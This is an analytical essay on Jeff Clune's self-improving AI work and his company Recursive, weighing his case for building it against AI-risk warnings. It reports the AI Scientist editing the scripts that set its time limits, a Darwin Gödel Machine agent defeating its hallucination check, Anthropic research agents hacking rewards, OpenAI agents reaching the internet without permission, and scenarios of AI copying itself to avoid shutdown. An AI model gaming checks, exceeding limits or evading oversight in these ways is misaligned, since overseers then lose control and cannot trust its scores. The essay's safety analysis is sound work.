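| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
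| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper decisions came from the starting agent giving its answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored higher, so a fairer comparison is the reviewer from the 2025 AI Scientist, which scored 0.630. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version of the older system is not statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore roughly matched the older system without needing people to adapt them to each task.

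The researchers then applied the evolved improvers to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, these improvers produced graders with a median score of 0.630, while the original improver still scored 0.0. The evolved improvers had learned some general methods, such as keeping a record of past results and notes on what to try next.

It is less clear that such gains compound. When the researchers let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, systems with earlier experience on other tasks reached 0.640 and systems starting afresh reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The experience helped at first but gave little or no advantage by the end. Zhang and colleagues state that they have not established self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

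The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Nature* papers acknowledge funding from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program. *Hyperagents* does not, and its three lead authors did the work as interns at Meta.

### Changed limits and gamed scores

Both the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine have interfered with the rules of their own experiments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Clune co-authored, collects 26 cases of surprising AI behavior. In one case, researchers had set time limits for the AI Scientist's experiments, and the system sometimes altered the scripts that controlled its runs instead of making the experiments faster.

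In a side study, the researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to find coding agents that hallucinated less. A hallucinating agent might, for instance, claim to have used a tool when it had not. One agent got a perfect score by defeating the check for hallucinations. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

A search for higher scores tends to find such shortcuts when they are within reach, as they were in both cases, so neither case is evidence that a system wanted to escape or deceive anyone. Schmidhuber's proof requirement would not have helped. If a machine's utility is its score on a flawed check, defeating the check increases its utility, and the machine could in principle prove that. The cases also don't show how common this behavior is, since Dharna and colleagues chose theirs for being surprising.

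The researchers ran all Darwin Gödel Machine agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They kept a record of every code change and did not put the agents to practical use. They report no harmful or malicious behavior. The hyperagent experiments had similar protections, and the researchers also withheld the final test tasks from the agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps agents from cheating on the final test but not from gaming the scores used during the search.

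Isolating an agent limits the damage it can do, but doesn't make its score a better measure of what people want. Preventing agents from changing the evaluation helps with that. The hyperagent experiments kept the evaluation fixed, partly for safety, but the researchers describe letting agents change it as a promising next step. That would make the system more fully self-improving, but would also remove one of the main checks on it.

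### Automated AI research in late 2026

Much of this line of work has moved to Clune's company, Recursive. According to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an account by the investor GV, four of the company's employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune. The paper has five authors, so if that is literally true, the whole team is at Recursive.

Recursive published its first results in June 2026. Amazon, which supplies Recursive with computing power, reports that Recursive's automated research system set records on three benchmarks. NanoChat and NanoGPT Speedrun test how efficiently small language models can be trained, and SOL-ExecBench tests how fast code can be made to run on AI chips. The system beat a record that people had built up over two years. These results are strong evidence that AI can do useful research, but weaker evidence of self-improvement, because better training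 methods for small models don't by themselves make the system a better researcher.

All three tasks are also scored quickly and automatically. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran several newer models on a version of the NanoGPT task without internet access. The best models, including Claude Fable 5, were much better than the others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

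The largest laboratories also use AI for their own research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning. The work cost about US$18,000. The agents also hacked the reward in ways nobody had foreseen. In another project, Anthropic had agents look for ways to correct ten known kinds of misbehavior in models. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours.

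People still choose the problems and decide what counts as success. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that self-improvement still depends on humans because they decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and because AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial exception to the first point because its agents propose their own changes, but people chose the benchmark used to judge those changes.

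## Clune's warnings about AI risk and his case for building self-improving AI

Clune is trying to build self-improving AI while warning that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. The most prominent warning he has co-written is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

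### The warnings

Bengio and colleagues thought that AI that outperforms people in many critical areas might arrive within this decade or the next. Such a system could develop harmful goals even if its developers meant well, because training rewards usually fail to capture everything the designers want and training data never covers every situation. It might then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself onto servers around the world to avoid being shut down. It might also gain power without plotting, if companies and armies that kept people in charge lost to faster rivals. The worst outcome they describe is human extinction.

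The paper already noted that AI was speeding up AI research by helping with programming and chip design. It also criticized existing rules for leaving out systems still in development. This gap matters because self-improving AI could become dangerous inside a company before the company releases it.

By the paper's estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Its main demands were:

- **Money:** major tech companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
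- **Safety cases:** developers of the most powerful systems should have to show, with evidence, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.
- **Audits:** outside auditors should get full access to these systems from the start of development.
- **"If-then" commitments:** major AI companies should state which safety measures they will take if specific dangerous capabilities appear.
- **Liability:** developers should be legally responsible for harms that they could have foreseen and prevented.
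- **Government powers:** governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary.

Stuart Russell, another co-author, said in a University of Oxford (2024) press release that increasing AI's capabilities before we understand how to make it safe is "utterly reckless." The paper is milder and contains no call to stop work on self-improving AI, so Clune didn't break a promise by co-founding Recursive. But it sets a standard for judging developers' actions.

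Clune has also warned about nearer dangers. In a 2023 article for the Canadian magazine Maclean's, he argued that AI would let fraudsters deceive people on a new scale. His *Press Coverage* page lists two articles from the same year on more extreme risks, one in the Globe and Mail about experts who foresee doom and one in the New Yorker about runaway AI.

Several governments and organizations have asked him for advice. Clune lists these roles in his CV, among others:

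- In 2023 he gave the Canadian government feedback on AI safety regulation and discussed regulation privately with Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader.
- In 2024 Bengio and a Canadian deputy minister invited him to join the Responsible and Safe AI Advisory Group, which advises the federal government on AI risks. He is still a member.
- From 2024 to 2025 he chaired the Vector Institute's AI Trust and Safety Committee.
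- From 2025 to 2026 he was a scientific advisor to LawZero, Bengio's AI safety nonprofit.

### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive launched publicly on May 13, 2026, eight days before CIFAR renewed Clune's chair. The company had raised more than US$650 million at a valuation of US$4.65 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. GV, Google's venture capital arm, led the round with the US firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The company had fewer than 30 employees, in London and San Francisco. Clune is one of eight founders, and the chief executive is Richard Socher, previously chief scientist at Salesforce.

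In its launch statement, Recursive predicted that the fastest path to superintelligence would be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The company plans to start with AI research and then move on to other sciences. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, a speaker for Recursive explains that AI would automate the whole process of coming up with research ideas, carrying them out and checking them. This goes well beyond the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote the code around a fixed model. Socher expects it to take years, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

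In its launch statement, Recursive speaks of creating this advance "safely." Clune goes a little further in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an essay he wrote after co-founding the company. He promises that Recursive will prioritize safety and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and expand this work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful.

This is much vaguer than what he and his co-authors asked of developers in 2024. He doesn't say in the essay how much of the budget will go to safety, which capabilities would make the company stop, or whether outsiders will be able to inspect its systems. "As needed" also leaves the company to decide when more safety work is necessary, whereas an if-then commitment is meant to settle that in advance. The essay is a personal statement, so the company may have more detailed plans, but outsiders would need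 these details to check whether it keeps its promise.

Some of the 2024 demands arguably don't apply to Recursive yet. The paper reserved its strictest measures for the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, to spare low-risk research from bureaucracy. Recursive had not raised enough money by its launch to buy such a computer. However, the exemption was for small, *predictable* models, and Recursive can hardly claim to be building those when it hopes its AI will invent things nobody anticipated. It could also adopt the measures that don't require a large company now, such as publishing a list of capabilities that would trigger a pause.

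### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Clune writes in the essay that he has thought about the risks for over a decade and has lost sleep over them. He gives three reasons for going ahead. The first is that the benefits of superintelligence outweigh its risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create great abundance, give everyone an excellent education and meet people's needs without destroying ecosystems. He expects massive disruption along the way and thinks society will have to rethink how it distributes resources.

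Few of Clune's critics would deny that the benefits could be enormous, but they disagree with him about the risks. Bengio and colleagues also mention curing diseases and raising living standards, if people manage AI carefully. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, calls the pursuit of fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

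Clune gives no probability of catastrophe in his essay, so readers can't tell whether he would still build self-improving AI if the chance were 1%, 10% or 30%. Others in the field have given estimates. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

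The essay also compares building superintelligence only with never having it, leaving out the option of building it later. During a delay, people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. If that chance were 10%, the delay would have to remove only about one-fourteenth of it.

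This calculation leaves out nonfatal suffering, which is a reason to hurry, and future generations, which are a reason for caution. It also leaves out the help people could get from less powerful AI in the meantime. Still, it suggests that even very large benefits don't justify haste if waiting makes the technology noticeably safer.

Clune's best reply is that waiting might not make self-improving AI safer. If careful researchers stop and others carry on, people who worry less about the technology will build it a little later. His case therefore depends heavily on his second reason, that somebody will build it anyway.

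### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

Clune believes humanity is certain to make self-improving AI, so he concludes that the best thing he can do is help make it as safe and beneficial as possible. He wants the best researchers to work on it, especially those who care about safety, though he says he respects those who refuse.

There is good evidence that others have already made substantial progress toward self-improving AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are both pursuing it, as is a separate, similarly named startup, Ricursive Intelligence. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR called this estimate highly uncertain, and Anthropic,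 which commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence.

AI self-improvement already exists in a weak sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. But this is very different from a process that runs without people, and it doesn't make such a process inevitable.

"Inevitable" also doesn't mean "soon." In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper warning about an "intelligence explosion," in which AI that automates AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, summarized the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which explains how this could happen. Only thousands of people work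 on the most advanced AI, but once AI can do their jobs, companies could run the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would help build even better AI.

Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the researchers cite tentative extrapolations suggesting AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They warn that society might fail to adapt, that people might lose control of AI and that checks on power might weaken. The paper supports Clune's view that powerful self-improving AI is coming, perhaps quickly. But the researchers want governments to act before an explosion begins, which would make little sense if they thought nobody could influence when or how it happens.

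Developers also have some control over their pace. In September 2026, several AI executives called for slower development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all." According to Stan, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its agents reached the internet without permission. A pause at one company doesn't stop its rivals, but it shows that a leading developer can stop for a while.

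Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to study whether to start self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. An invented example shows how much can depend on what each side expects. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to wait or start. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B:

| | B waits | B starts |
|---|---|---|
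| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A starts** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A is sure what B will do, it should do the same, since starting gives it 3 instead of 0 if B starts, and waiting gives it 10 instead of 6 if B waits. If A is unsure, it should wait when it thinks the chance that B will wait is above 3/7, or about 43%. In this game, both developers prefer that neither starts, but each may start because it expects the other to, so believing that self-improving AI is inevitable helps bring it about.

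The conclusion would change with different numbers. If starting were better for A whatever B did, only an enforceable rule, not a change of expectations, would keep A from starting. If a race between two developers were far more dangerous for everyone than one developer working alone, A should stay out even after B had started. Conitzer argues that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement, so it is hard to know which game the real developers are playing.

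Clune could reply that the real situation is harder than any of these. It involves many companies and several governments, and each would struggle to check that the others were waiting. This is a strong reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will last, but a weaker objection to binding rules. In a statement aimed at Anthropic, Aguirre urged the company to stop and to push for legislation that would make its competitors stop too. Clune and his co-authors asked in 2024 for governments to have the power to halt development. He could consistently support such rules while building self-improving AI, but his essay doesn't discuss them.

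### What one more developer changes

Even if someone will build self-improving AI whatever Clune does, it doesn't follow that he should help start another company to do it. A new competitor pushes the others to move faster, and Bengio and colleagues warn that competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. Recursive also employs skilled people who could have worked on safety elsewhere, and its discoveries may help its rivals.

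Recursive is small compared with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may not speed up the race very much, but it may also be too small to make the outcome safer. To make the outcome safer overall, it would need influence out of proportion to its size, and more influence on safety than on speed.

This could happen, since a small company can discover a safety method that every large one then adopts. People who build self-improving systems also learn about the systems' failures early, and Clune has a good record of reporting them. For example, he and his colleagues published the case in which the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check for hallucinations. If Recursive did reach powerful self-improving AI first, it would matter a great deal whether the people in charge were willing to slow down.

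However, good ideas for making AI more capable spread just as easily as good ideas for making it safe. Recursive's stated aim is to find the fastest path to superintelligence, and its investors have paid for progress toward it. Clune's concern about safety is a reason to trust him more than a developer who has none, but it doesn't show that his company will put safety first when safety and progress conflict. A safety commitment that outsiders could check would be better evidence of that.

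Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, criticizes Anthropic more harshly, accusing it of wearing "two faces" because it warns the public about self-improvement while boasting about its progress to investors. The charge fits Clune less well, since he discusses the risks and his reasons for going ahead in the same essay, though this openness doesn't reduce the risks.

### Can open-ended methods make AI safer?

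Clune's third reason is that open-ended algorithms and self-improvement can themselves make AI development safer. He gives three examples from his own work and that of others at Recursive:

- **Rainbow Teaming** (2024) generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Like MAP-Elites, it keeps the best example of each kind, in this case the most effective attack.
- **Automated Capability Discovery** (2025) uses a model to invent tasks that reveal what a model can and can't do, including abilities nobody thought to test.
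- **Foundation Model Self-Play** (2025) has models compete by inventing new strategies. When one side attacks a system and the other defends it, each new attack gives the defender something to fix.

Open-ended methods suit this task because they search for surprises, whereas human testers tend to look for the problems they expect. Clune says the methods can help developers understand a model's weaknesses and patch them automatically. For instance, a developer might train the model to refuse harmful requests that a search has uncovered.

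But finding and fixing some faults doesn't show that none remain. Bengio and colleagues make this point about tests for dangerous capabilities, which can sometimes reveal a capability but can't reliably rule one out. They also warn that an advanced system might behave well only because it is being tested. A search that judges a model by its answers could miss this.

A system that improves itself may also undo an earlier fix, so developers would need the continuous monitoring that Sheth and colleagues recommend. Automated testing makes this monitoring much more practical, but it has to keep up with a system designed to improve faster and faster.

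The examples also don't by themselves give Clune a reason to build self-improving superintelligence, though they are good reasons to do open-ended research on safety. All three are ways to find weaknesses in existing models, and none requires a company to build AI that improves itself without human help. A safety laboratory could use them to test other developers' models.

The best argument for going further is that human testers and their current tools may be unable to find the faults of systems much more capable than they are. Perhaps only AI that improves at a similar rate could find them. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed experienced researchers at finding ways to correct known kinds of misbehavior, which is some evidence that AI can help.

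People would then have to trust the AI that does the checking, and a self-improving safety tester could learn to game its scores, as some of Anthropic's agents did. The paper that Clune co-signed in 2024 says instead that people need to learn how to make AI systems safe and aligned before relying on more powerful AI for defense. If self-improvement speeds up safety research and everything else equally, developers will have better tools but less time to use them. Clune's argument is strongest if self-improvement helps safety research more than it helps capabilities, and his essay gives no evidence that it will.
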